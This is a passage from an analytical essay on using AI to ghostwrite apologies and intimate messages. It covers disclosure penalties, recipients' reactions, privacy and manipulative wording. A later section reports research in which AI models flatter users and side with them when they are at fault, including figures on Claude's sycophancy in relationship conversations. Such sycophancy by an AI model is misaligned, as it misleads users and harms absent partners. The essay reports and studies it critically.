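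Jamie could solve much of this problem by showing Kia his whole conversation with ChatGPT, including his notes and the drafts he rejected, so that she could see which ideas were his. Battisti's original argument leaves out this case, in which Jamie is open, makes an effort and clearly cares. If Kia still objected, she might just prefer his own words, and it is hard to see how he would have wronged her unless he knew she expected them. She would have less evidence of his remorse at first if ChatGPT helped, but she would also have to wait to judge an apology he wrote himself, since he would not have shown much remorse if he then forgot their next dinner.

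### Who decides which duties are personal

According to Battisti, whether disclosed delegation wrongs the recipient depends on what the partners can reasonably expect of each other. Some couples might want to shop for groceries together, while others only care that someone buys the food. A couple could similarly agree that AI may help with apologies, and then neither would wrong the other by using it openly. Because the expectations must be reasonable, presumably neither partner could insist that the other personally write every text about the shopping.

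The difficult case is a couple whose reasonable expectations differ. One Reddit user quoted by Wang and Luppi compared using AI to "picking out a nice greeting card". Another insisted that an apology doesn't really come from someone who needs AI to write it. Wang and Luppi consider both positions coherent, and partners could easily disagree in this way. Battisti gives no rule for settling such a disagreement. Since Jamie owes the apology to Kia, her expectation should probably prevail if he knew about it or could easily have asked. If he had no way of knowing and told her about ChatGPT at once, she may be disappointed, but he has hardly wronged her.

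Surveys can show what a sender should expect when he knows little about the recipient's views. In *What if I Use Help for This?*, Wei, Kang and Liu asked 114 US adults about 25 things a close friend might do for them. For each, participants rated how bothered they would be, and how inappropriate it would be, if the friend used an AI system or an online community such as Reddit instead of doing it alone. The combined ratings ran from 1 to 7, with 7 the strongest objection.

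| What the friend does | Objection to AI help | Objection to help from people online |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a romantic partner | 5.55 | 5.82 |
| Writes supportive messages in a time of need | 5.34 | 4.53 |
| Writes a birthday card | 5.14 | 5.09 |
| Writes a poem | 5.14 | 4.61 |
| Writes about their feelings about the friendship | 4.84 | 4.78 |
| Writes a gratitude letter | 3.90 | 3.37 |
| Recommends jobs that suit the person's skills | 3.45 | 3.36 |
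| Writes a song | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| Recommends a news story | 2.85 | 2.62 |

AI help scored above the midpoint of 4 for 11 of the 25 activities, and human help did for 8. People who objected to one usually objected to the other (correlation 0.81). This fits Weirich's view that the main problem is handing over the task, not that a machine performs it. But the human helpers were strangers online, so the survey cannot show how people feel about advice from a mutual friend.

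Participants objected more when an activity seemed subjective or when they thought it important that the friend made a sincere effort. But sincerity alone does not explain the ratings, because participants mostly accepted AI help with recommending jobs, one of the two activities where sincere effort mattered most to them. Battisti's distinction makes sense of this, since a friend should want to help, but the advice is useful only if the job is suitable.

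It is not obvious why people object to AI help with a poem but not with a song, or with a birthday card but not with a gratitude letter. Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so the margin of error is about a point either way and the exact order means little. The list also included no apology, condolence or breakup message. The larger Kent studies did cover apologies, and Collins reports that people judged AI users most harshly for those, love letters and wedding vows, and far less harshly for recipes or schedules. The studies suggest that a sender should assume an apology is personal unless the recipient has indicated otherwise.

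### Senders who need help

If people owe only the apology they are able to give, a clumsy one can fulfill the duty. This should reassure senders who find writing hard, but a clumsy apology may not end the quarrel. The recipient can mistake awkward wording for coldness, and some senders turned to AI because their own attempts sounded defensive.

Dyslexia is the easiest case. Correcting a dyslexic sender's spelling is proofreading, and it leaves the thinking to him. The thinking is also his if he finds writing so difficult that he dictates what he did and why he regrets it, and an assistant turns this into sentences. A strict ban on co-authorship would rule out this help, which is a good reason to base the duty on thought rather than wording.

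Battisti thinks that AI translation may strengthen the relationships of couples who do not share a first language by making it easier for them to argue and make up. Battisti, who is not a native English speaker, used ChatGPT for language support in both papers, including to check for typos, but states that all the ideas, sentences and arguments were the author's own. A sender who knows less English may find it difficult to limit an assistant to language support. If he asks it to make three plain sentences sound natural, it may turn "I am sorry I was late" into "I'm heartbroken that I let you down." He may not notice how much stronger this is, and his partner may believe that he feels it. Asking for a literal translation, or having the result translated back, would reduce this risk.

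Autistic senders may have another reason to want help. Weirich argues that much communication follows social scripts, and that the taboo on drawing attention to them disadvantages neurodivergent people, some of whom may find openly acknowledged scripts easier. An autistic man might tell his partner that he uses an AI-written outline for difficult conversations. If he has always prepared for them with scripts, the outline also fits the person she knows, so Battisti's consistency condition can count in his favor. Sudden flowery prose might seem far less like him. These points apply only to people who want such help, and an autistic sender may well prefer to write his own direct message.

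Grief can make writing temporarily impossible. Weirich suggests that it could be merciful to let an AI write the first draft of a sympathy letter for someone whose own trauma the task might reawaken. Seeking help may even be an act of care if a person feels unable to express themselves as the recipient deserves. Sahebi and Montefiore return to the friend who delivered an AI-written eulogy and suppose that she was too grief-stricken to write one in time for the funeral. They conclude that not mentioning the AI might then be permissible, though still an objectionable kind of deception. She could avoid deceiving the family by telling them beforehand that she had tried to write something and could not. The family still wouldn't hear a eulogy in her own words, but they would know why.

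## How recipients react when they learn that AI helped

In most experiments, people think less of a sender or a message once they learn that AI helped write it. This drop is known as the disclosure penalty. Its size depends on the kind of message, and nearly all the evidence comes from people judging imaginary senders.

### The first experiments

In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Liu, Kang and Wei asked 208 people to imagine that a close friend had supported them, given them advice or celebrated their birthday. Some learned that the friend had done this alone, some that AI had helped, and the rest that another person had.

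When participants learned that AI had helped, they thought the friend had made less effort. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less sure how invested the friend was in it. The Decoder reports that they found the AI-assisted replies less appropriate because the friend seemed to have made less effort, regardless of the quality of the reply. The lead author, Bingjie Liu, stressed in Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) that the effect goes beyond the message itself.

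Help from another person did about as much damage as help from AI. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of help in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or appropriateness. With roughly 70 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference. But the result fits the same researchers' survey of 25 friendly activities, in which people who objected to AI help usually objected to human help too.

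*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) reports that Glikson and Asscher (2023) found readers considered apology emails less authentic, and were less willing to forgive the sender, when AI tools were involved. The penalty did not appear when AI had only translated or corrected the apology. Readers therefore seem to distinguish between help with language and help with content, roughly as Battisti does.

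*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports an early experiment in which labeling texts as AI-assisted made no significant difference to how readers rated their tone, their clarity or how well they conveyed the sender's intent. Most of the readers were university students in science and engineering, who may be unusually comfortable with AI. They were also judging the text, whereas Liu's participants were judging a friend. A recipient can find an apology clear and warm and still think less of the sender for having AI write it.

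### Weaker evidence or bad evidence

A recipient who learns that a sender used AI might think less of him for two reasons. She may take the AI use as a sign that he is cold or calculating. Or she may learn less about him from the message, so that a kind apology does little to persuade her that he is kind.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* describes two experiments, with 399 participants in all, that included unpleasant messages to separate two possible reasons why labeling a message as AI-assisted could make its sender seem colder. If using AI looks bad in itself, the label should make every sender seem colder. If using AI only weakens the message as evidence about the sender, the label should make someone who apologizes seem less warm, but someone who blames the recipient seem less cold.

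In the first experiment, 119 people imagined organizing a neighborhood event with a friend called John, which drew harsh criticism at a community meeting. John then sent a text that either apologized or blamed the participant. ChatGPT wrote both texts, but only half the participants saw a line saying that AI had helped with parts of the message. They rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate this way, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two ratings into a score:

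V = R_warm / (R_warm + R_cold)

Suppose a participant rates the apology 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one. The score is 0.8, so the apology is good evidence of warmth. If the ratings are 6 and 4, the score falls to 0.6. At 0.5 the apology isn't evidence either way, and below that it suggests coldness. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, the score is the probability of warmth that Bayes' rule gives for a recipient who starts out thinking John is equally likely to be warm or cold.

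The AI label made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the blame weaker evidence of coldness. The second experiment added messages of thanks and bragging, and participants directly rated how warm John seemed. The label lowered these ratings for thanks and apologies, but not for bragging and blame. Both results favor the explanation that AI mainly makes messages less informative.

If a man sends a cruel breakup message and his partner learns that AI helped write it, she may assume that the cruelty came from the software. That could spare her some pain. But if he chose the harsh words himself, it could also mislead her about him, which matters if she is considering going back to him.

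In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) report that participants thought people who used AI were lazier and less caring, and valued the outsourced work less. Outsourcing damaged opinions of a person's character particularly for social tasks, though not consistently across all tasks. According to a summary on the University of Kent's website, participants still thought less of people who used AI for personal messages even when those people finished the task themselves and gave good reasons for using it.

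The two sets of findings are compatible. A recipient can think a man is lazy because of the way he wrote his apology, and also think its kind words show little about him. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Claessens said that people already use printed birthday cards and put other people's poems in love notes, but that something about how effortless AI is puts people off.

Both research teams compared AI-assisted messages with messages that the sender wrote alone. A sender who struggles to find the words may otherwise send no apology, and an apology that scores 0.6 still improves the recipient's opinion of him.

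### Which messages suffer most

In most experiments, people know about the AI before they judge the sender. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) instead let readers form an impression first, which is closer to what happens when a recipient finds out later. They asked 261 people in Japan to read four texts each and rate the author. They then told the readers what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings.

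AI had in fact written every text, with light human proofreading. The researchers randomly assigned the percentages, which ranged from 0 to 100, so texts with high percentages were no worse than those with low ones.

When readers learned that AI had helped, they generally considered the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. Their opinions fell most for the social and interpersonal texts, which were an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter and a note of encouragement to a friend in the hospital. Readers said that the text had lost its human sincerity, that the author had made less effort, or that AI did not belong in such a message. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, and some appreciated it.

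The study also included an apology letter, but the researchers grouped it under persuasion with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article, so the group's average is weak evidence about apologies. Participants answered the same questions before and after learning that AI had helped, so some of the drop may come from people changing their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

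### The disclosure paradox

Sahebi and colleagues asked 547 people to read a work email or social media post in which someone called JT supported remote work. Participants then learned who had written it and rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| What participants learned | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT partly wrote it and used AI to refine it | 4.80 | 5.38 |
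| AI wrote it without JT's help or oversight | 4.15 | 4.11 |

AI assistance lowered trust in the author of a social media post, but the small difference for a work email could be due to chance. Text written entirely by AI did badly in both settings. Neither setting is intimate, and other studies suggest that the penalty would be larger for a love letter.

All participants also answered two general questions. They rated the importance of disclosing AI help with writing at 5.40 out of 7. Asked how a disclosure would affect their view of a text, they averaged 4.17, where 4 meant no change. They therefore expected disclosure to make little difference, yet those who learned of AI help usually judged JT more harshly. Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox, in which people consider disclosure important but penalize senders who disclose, giving senders a reason not to do so.

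The contradiction is milder than its name suggests, because the general questions were about people who had used AI to help them write, and such help barely affected trust in the work email. The largest penalties were for text that AI had written alone.

Participants also learned about the AI use from the researchers rather than from JT, so they had no chance to give JT credit for honesty, even though "honest" and "sincere" were among the qualities they rated. The experiment measures how people react to knowing that a sender used AI, and they may react differently when the sender volunteers it.

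Whether a sender gains by hiding AI use depends on how likely the recipient is to find out and how she would react. Let *H* be her opinion of him if she believes he wrote the message alone, *D* her opinion if he tells her about the AI, *F* her opinion if she finds out, and *q* the chance that she does. Silence is better for his reputation, on average, if

(1 − *q*)*H* + *qF* > *D*, which means *q* < (*H* − *D*) / (*H* − *F*)

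If *H* is 5.59 and *D* is 4.80, as in the social media post, and finding out would lower her opinion to 3, the threshold is 0.79 / 2.59, or about 31%. A sender who cared only about his reputation would stay silent if he thought the risk of discovery was lower than that. If finding out lowered her opinion no more than being told, hiding the AI would always be at least as good for his reputation as disclosing it.

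The risk of discovery is probably low for a single message, since recipients rarely think of AI and are bad at detecting it, but it grows with each message sent. If each message carries an independent 3% chance of discovery, a man who sends 40 has about a 70% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). A recipient who discovers one AI-written card is also likely to ask about the others.

A sender who hides AI help because the recipient would think less of him overlooks her interests. She may want to know about the AI precisely because it would change her opinion, so the reaction that discourages him from telling her is also a sign that the information matters to her.

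### How much the sender explains

When a sender admits to a little help from AI, the recipient may assume the AI did much more. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, three groups of 350 people rated advice labeled as coming from a human, from AI, or from both. The "human + AI" label reduced perceived empathy as much as the "AI" label did, though both effects were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

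Sahebi's readers did give JT credit for writing part of the text, possibly because they learned that the AI had helped JT "refine and present their thoughts". That description makes it clear that the thoughts were JT's, while "human + AI" could mean anything from an AI correcting a doctor's punctuation to a doctor approving an AI's text without reading it. But medical advice also differs from a post about remote work in many other ways.

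Fan, Liu and Pan (2026) studied AI-assisted romantic messages and found, according to Wang and Luppi, that the more AI was involved, the less receivers felt that the sender had made an effort, been authentic or written the message themselves. A brief disclosure by the sender only partly made up for this.

Disclosure could help despite the disclosure penalty, because that penalty is measured against the opinion of a recipient who suspects nothing. If a woman already suspects that her boyfriend had help, hearing it from him may improve her opinion of him, because at least he is being honest.

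The man who forgot the dinner could write, "ChatGPT helped me with this," but his girlfriend would have to guess how much. Or he could write, "I made notes about what I did and why it hurt you, and ChatGPT helped me sound less defensive." In the second version he tells her which part was his, which should restore some of the evidence that the label removes. It probably won't remove the penalty, because the Kent participants rated AI users lower even when those users had good reasons. She also has to take his word for the notes unless he shows them to her.

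### Feeling heard by a message that AI wrote

Suppose a woman texts a friend that her father is dying. The friend pastes her text into an AI assistant and sends her the assistant's reply, which comforts her more than anything the friend would have written. Experiments suggest that this could realistically happen, but that it depends on her not knowing that AI wrote the reply.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) compared how heard people felt after receiving replies from humans and from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally found the AI replies more supportive, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, human and AI replies did equally well, so the benefit of the AI's better wording was about equal to the benefit of believing that a person had written the reply.

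A message secretly ghostwritten by AI may make the recipient feel more heard than one her friend wrote alone or one openly attributed to AI, because it combines the advantage of the AI's wording with her belief that it came from her friend.

Even suspecting that AI helped may make a message seem less empathetic. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a study, apparently by Rubin and colleagues (2025), in which everyone received AI-written replies with randomly assigned labels. It reports that participants found the replies labeled as human more empathetic, but less so the more they believed that the person had edited them with AI. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so a reply that seemed cold may have aroused the suspicion.

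The woman whose father is dying felt better on a terrible evening, and learning about the AI later does not change that. Some of her relief may not have depended on her friend. *Third-party evaluators* describes another experiment in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI.

But she has also formed beliefs about her friend that may be false. She thinks he read her message closely and understood what she was afraid of, so she may confide in him again or count on him at the funeral. If he only skimmed it, she may find when they next meet that he doesn't remember what she told him, and she has lost the chance to look for support from someone who was paying attention.

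She may also have preferred a worse reply that he wrote himself. The title of *People choose to receive human empathy* indicates that people tend to choose empathy from a human even though they rate AI's more highly. They evidently want something besides well-chosen words. This woman could have asked a chatbot for comfort, but she wrote to her friend instead.

### Being told and finding out

Recipients who find out about the AI on their own complain that the sender did not write the message and that he hid this. The most popular reply to the wife in the Reddit thread was mainly about the concealment: "It's the lying about it that would be the dealbreaker for me." Other recipients whom Wang and Luppi quote, with light paraphrasing, cared more that the sender had not written the message. One asked whether her partner couldn't have put "even a LITTLE soul" into his apology.

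Some recipients also regretted what they had revealed in return. One partner felt "tricked and betrayed" after sharing painful feelings and receiving AI-generated answers. Constructor University quotes Ante on dating app users who felt "stupid" for opening up emotionally, and Blockchain Research Lab describes a male user who had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself before he learned that her words were scripted.

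Learning that AI helped can also change how the recipient sees the past. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a wife initially thinks her husband is equally likely to be devoted or indifferent, and that a devoted husband is twice as likely as an indifferent one to write a loving card. If each card is independent evidence, then after five cards the odds of devotion are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

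Suppose an AI-written card is only 1.1 times as likely to come from a devoted husband as from one who isn't. If his wife learns that AI wrote one of the five cards, the odds that he is devoted fall to 2⁴ × 1.1, or 17.6 to 1, and she is still 95% sure that he is. If AI wrote all five, the odds are 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 to 1, and she is only 62% sure.

A wife who discovers that a card was written by AI does not know whether it was the only one. Her husband can tell her it was, but she has much less reason to believe him than if he had been honest about the card before she found out. This added credibility is probably the main advantage of disclosure for both of them, and experiments with a single message cannot detect it.

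When partners were told that AI had helped, negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones in Wang and Luppi's collection. Some partners, though, were reassured that the sender wanted to "get it right". In one of the exceptions, a woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to some difficult conversations that they needed to have, and she decided that "he cared".

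These accounts cannot show how much better recipients react when the sender tells them about the AI than when they find out on their own. People with a grievance are more likely to post, and senders who disclose may differ from those who don't. A husband who tells his wife he used ChatGPT may be more honest and attentive in general, and she may be reacting to those qualities.

Some of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed viewed AI help more favorably. One woman said that a man's use of AI would suggest to her that "he wants to continue with me". Another thought it would show that he took their conversation seriously. A third disagreed, because she wanted people to get to know her through her own expressions and felt that someone using AI was "taking a shortcut" in building a relationship with her.

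Most of these women were imagining someone else's AI use, but the daughter who was moved by her mother's questions to a chatbot had discovered them, so finding out is not always worse than being told. Nothing her mother had hidden made the relationship look better than it was. The daughter learned of an effort she had not known about, whereas the wife in the Reddit thread learned that an effort she had believed in had not been made.

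The mother had asked only for advice. Wan and Hwang's interviewees generally disliked having AI write their messages to people close to them because they found its wording "machine-like". Their tolerance for AI advice is therefore poor evidence that they would welcome an AI-written apology.

Constructor University reports that Ante considers optional, verifiable disclosure the best of several imperfect policies for dating platforms. A ban would be hard to enforce and could hurt people who use AI to overcome anxiety or a language barrier. But if disclosure is optional and makes matches less interested, the senders whose matches would most want to know have the strongest reason not to disclose.

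### The Vanderbilt email

The best-known public case is an email about the Michigan State shooting that Vanderbilt's Peabody College sent in February 2023. The email upset many people. The college had disclosed in a note at the end that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT.

The note revealed that the college had used AI. If the office had left it out, most students would probably have taken the message for an ordinary official email. The college would have avoided the criticism by being less open, which is the incentive that worries Sahebi and colleagues.

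The students had a reason to want the information, so they weren't simply punishing honesty. An official message after a shooting is supposed to show that somebody at the college took the time to think about frightened students. From the note, they learned that this might not have happened. Givi and colleagues mention research in which people reacted more negatively to company messages when they learned that AI had written them, especially when they expected personal effort, as in a boss's expression of sympathy after a tragedy.

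The way the college disclosed the AI use may have made things worse. The note cited ChatGPT as a source but did not explain why the staff used it or what they added. A named administrator could at least have told recipients that she had struggled to write about the shooting and had used ChatGPT for a first draft.

The case is a limited guide to private messages. A student who gets an email addressed to everyone doesn't expect the writer to know her, so she loses less than a widow who learns that her husband's closest friend had AI write his condolences. The student may also find it easier to complain, while the widow might say nothing, and the friend would never learn that he had hurt her. The outcry also doesn't show what most students thought, since those who didn't mind had little reason to speak up.

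### What imagined messages cannot show about lasting relationships

Liu's participants reported being less satisfied with a friendship they had imagined a few minutes earlier. They had no memories of the friend to weigh against one AI-assisted message. Someone who received such a message from a real friend of ten years might not mind, or might be far more hurt than the participants could imagine.

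Participants also couldn't reply to the sender. In a real relationship, learning that AI helped often starts a conversation in which the sender can explain, apologize again or make things worse. The woman who concluded that her husband cared did so after they had talked, and a rating collected before that conversation would have shown only her annoyance.

Most of the experiments hold the text constant and vary only what people know about its author. This isolates the effect of knowing, but it leaves out whatever AI changes about the text. A man who uses ChatGPT to make his messages less harsh may quarrel less with his girlfriend, but also have an awkward conversation with her when she finds out. Hohenstein's experiment with smart replies found both a benefit from using them and a harm when a partner suspected their use, but the participants were strangers who chatted for only a few minutes.

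Time could change reactions in either direction. Couples may get used to AI help, much as people accept printed cards. Or a recipient may forgive one AI-written apology but not the tenth, because by then the partner is using AI to deal with every argument. In Wang and Luppi's material, one person complained that a partner's first response to every argument was to ask ChatGPT, adding, "ChatGPT doesn't have feelings, I DO." Another felt "ambushed" by a robot's opinions whenever he and his girlfriend argued. Both knew about the AI, so disclosure had not solved their problem.

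The closest thing to evidence about longer periods comes from Wan and Hwang's interviewees, who described their own relationships. About half thought that AI advice had made little or no difference. The other half thought it had helped, and one man said he was dating his girlfriend because of it. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, often because they felt they had learned to handle such situations themselves. If the same happened with ghostwriting, recipients might eventually get better messages that senders wrote themselves. But copying a finished apology probably teaches a sender less than using advice to work out what to say.

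Those interviews included only the people who used AI. The man's girlfriend might agree that AI helped them get together, or she might not know he used it. A better study would follow couples for months and ask each partner separately how much AI they used, how much they thought the other used, and how the relationship was going. Researchers could randomly ask some senders to disclose their AI use and leave others to do as they normally would. This design would still involve some of the secrecy being studied, because recipients in the second group would have to agree to take part without learning what their partners were doing.

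## How a draft based on one side's account affects the other person

When an AI assistant helps write a message about a quarrel, it changes what the message says, and it usually has only the sender's account. These changes can help or harm the recipient whether or not she learns that an AI was involved.

Suppose the man who forgot the dinner tells ChatGPT that he got held up at work, that his girlfriend is furious and that she tends to overreact. He pastes in her text and asks for a reply, but doesn't mention that he also forgot the two previous dinners. ChatGPT has only her text and his account to work from, so its draft cannot take those dinners into account.

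Writing any reply requires assumptions about what she meant and who was at fault. Wang and Luppi point out that choosing words for someone means anticipating how they will understand them, so an assistant that writes to a partner also interprets that partner. If ChatGPT treats her text as an overreaction, it may write that he is sorry she "felt hurt" and suggest talking when she is calmer. If it treats the text as a fair complaint, it will probably just have him admit that he forgot. The girlfriend sees only the finished reply, so she can object to its content but can't correct the description it was based on, because she doesn't know that description exists.

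A friend helping to write the message would also hear the sender's side first, but may know the recipient. For *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (2025), Fu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had ended a close relationship. One doubted that AI could understand the nuances of the relationship because, unlike the interviewee's friends, it had never met the partner.

One-sided accounts can also build up over months. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, a woman called Claire describes reading her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT threads. He had presented everyday disagreements, even her wish that he would call more often, as evidence that he could not cope with the relationship. "He would only tell it the bad things," she said. She suspects that this made the relationship look worse to him than it was. Her account is also one-sided, and he may have had good reasons to leave.

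### Taking the sender's side

An assistant can make a one-sided account worse by agreeing with it too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, heard from undergraduates that their peers were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). Some said the AI had quickly taken their side.

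*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

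The Reddit users had also read only the author's side and still saw the fault, so missing information can't explain why the models so often didn't. Missing information becomes the main problem when a sender leaves out the damaging facts, as the man did with the two earlier dinners. Even a very frank assistant might then take his side.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for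 example by apologizing.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

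Of these results, the messages participants wrote are the closest to what a recipient would see. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the messages they wrote after reading a disapproving reply, compared with 50% of those written after an approving one. Part of the reason may be that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

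These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the gap could come from approval making people stubborn, disapproval making them contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

It is also unclear whether more apologies would have been better in the live chats. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, so some participants may have been right and owed nobody an apology. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they did it.

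The participants were getting advice about a dispute, whereas many senders have already decided to apologize when they ask for a draft. Sycophancy is less likely to change that decision, but it can still affect what they apologize for. The man might send a gracious apology for being "distracted by work lately" that never mentions the dinner. The risk is probably greater for recipients whose partners ask for "a reply" before deciding whether they did anything wrong.

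### Warnings and newer models

One proposed remedy is to warn users. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that treated their behavior as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or, in addition, that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

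The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 of a standard deviation. None of the banners detectably changed how much people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The study was large enough to rule out all but a very small increase in willingness to repair from the most severe warning, but it could not rule out a small effect on how much people felt they were in the right.

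In an experiment, Cheng and colleagues labeled the same reply as coming from either a person or AI. Participants trusted the reply less when it was labeled as AI, but it influenced them just as much. A sender who says "I know it just tells me what I want to hear" may therefore still send a colder message because of the AI's reply.

The warning experiment did not retest whether sycophancy reduces willingness to repair, because every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot. Like part of the original research, it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models may flatter people less often, but the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be sycophantic, so the results show how people respond to flattery, which need not change with newer models.

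Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that in real conversations Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of those where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. The 25% is not comparable with the 51% on Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues had selected posts whose writers were in the wrong.

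Anthropic lists "a flood of one-sided detail" among the patterns it used to build relationship scenarios for training. It then tested two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, on parts of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This is a demanding test of whether a model will disagree with a user, but it can't show whether the model is right about the absent partner, because nobody asks the partner.

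Users may not welcome more disagreement from an AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that most people who could choose among AI response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks of conversations in that style, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Users may find a partner who sometimes disagrees with them less satisfying to talk to than an assistant that rarely does.

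### The recipient's privacy

The girlfriend's angry text might also mention things she has told only her boyfriend, such as her panic attacks or her sister's divorce. When he pastes the text into ChatGPT, he gives those details to a company she did not choose.

One of Fu and colleagues' interviewees would "feel really bad" about putting an ex-partner's messages into AI without the ex knowing, "because it's also their texts". Another thought of such conversations as one-on-one and would want the other person's permission. Others worried about their own data. One feared that a company could build a profile of everything they had said when vulnerable. Another would let AI analyze text messages if it guaranteed not to share them with third parties, but the person who wrote those messages would have no say in whether to accept that guarantee.

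Two interviewees are very little evidence about how recipients feel, and both were imagining themselves as senders. Wang and Luppi note that research on couples and AI has mostly studied the partner who consults the system, because companies build these systems for individual users. They also cite Simmel's view that intimacy is special because of what each person shows only to the other. On this view, the boyfriend takes something from his girlfriend when he shares her text, even if no employee of the company reads it.

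A pasted text can also be passed on further than its sender expects. Anthropic tested newer models using conversations that people had shared through a feedback button. Those users had agreed to share them, but any partner whose messages were included probably had not.

Many people may be in her position. The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Many of those conversations presumably described someone else, even if most didn't include that person's messages.

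Most recipients will probably never notice any consequence. A friend who reads a recipient's text could do more damage than the company by repeating it to people the recipient knows. But she can ask a friend to keep quiet, and she can't ask a company to delete a text she doesn't know it has.

Protecting the recipient's privacy can make the account more one-sided. If a boyfriend describes his girlfriend's text instead of pasting it, her secrets stay between them, but ChatGPT gets none of the story in her own words. He might summarize a message about sitting alone in a restaurant for an hour as "She's angry that I work late." He could paste only the sentences about the dinner, which would protect most of her secrets and keep her complaint intact, but he would still be choosing what to share.

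### Clear wording and manipulative wording

Senders want their messages to have an effect, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. A man who forgot a dinner might ask ChatGPT to make his apology to his girlfriend less defensive because he hopes she will forgive him. If he regrets forgetting it and the revision makes his regret clearer, she can make a better-informed decision about whether to forgive him.

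A message becomes manipulative when it is meant to work by exploiting the recipient's fears or hiding what she needs to know. Suppose a man knows that his partner is afraid of being abandoned, and he asks for a message that will make her worry about losing him if she stays angry. A draft that says "I don't know how much more of this I can take" would be manipulative even if the statement were true, because he would be using it to frighten her into dropping a fair complaint.

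Senders can use the same methods to get someone to agree to something or keep quiet. A man who wants to borrow money from his ex might ask for a message that reminds her how guilty she felt about leaving. Someone who has treated a partner badly might ask for a warm note about "keeping this between us" so the partner won't tell friends who would see the problem.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the message would still work if the recipient knew why the sender chose those words. The girlfriend would hardly mind learning that her boyfriend had removed a sarcastic sentence, but she would mind if he had chosen one because it would frighten her. The test is imperfect, since a recipient might also resent harmless tact, but it depends on how the message works rather than on the writer's skill.

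A sender can also manipulate someone without planning to. The boyfriend may ask only for a calm reply, and the AI may write, "I need you to respect my boundaries around work." This sounds reasonable, but it presents her complaint about the dinner as something she did wrong. She may have ten minutes to answer a message that he spent an hour refining, and her angry reply will look unreasonable by comparison. A woman in one of the videos Wang and Luppi collected said it felt as if her boyfriend had "optimized the text instead of actually talking to me".

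Some people use AI to win arguments. Jimmie Manning, a professor of communication, told Time that people use it to analyze what a friend, boyfriend or parent has said and try to build "airtight arguments". Longreads summarizes reporting by Maggie Harrison Dupré in which people describe spouses using ChatGPT's outputs against them during fights. These accounts show that people use AI this way, but they come mainly from people who were unhappy about it.

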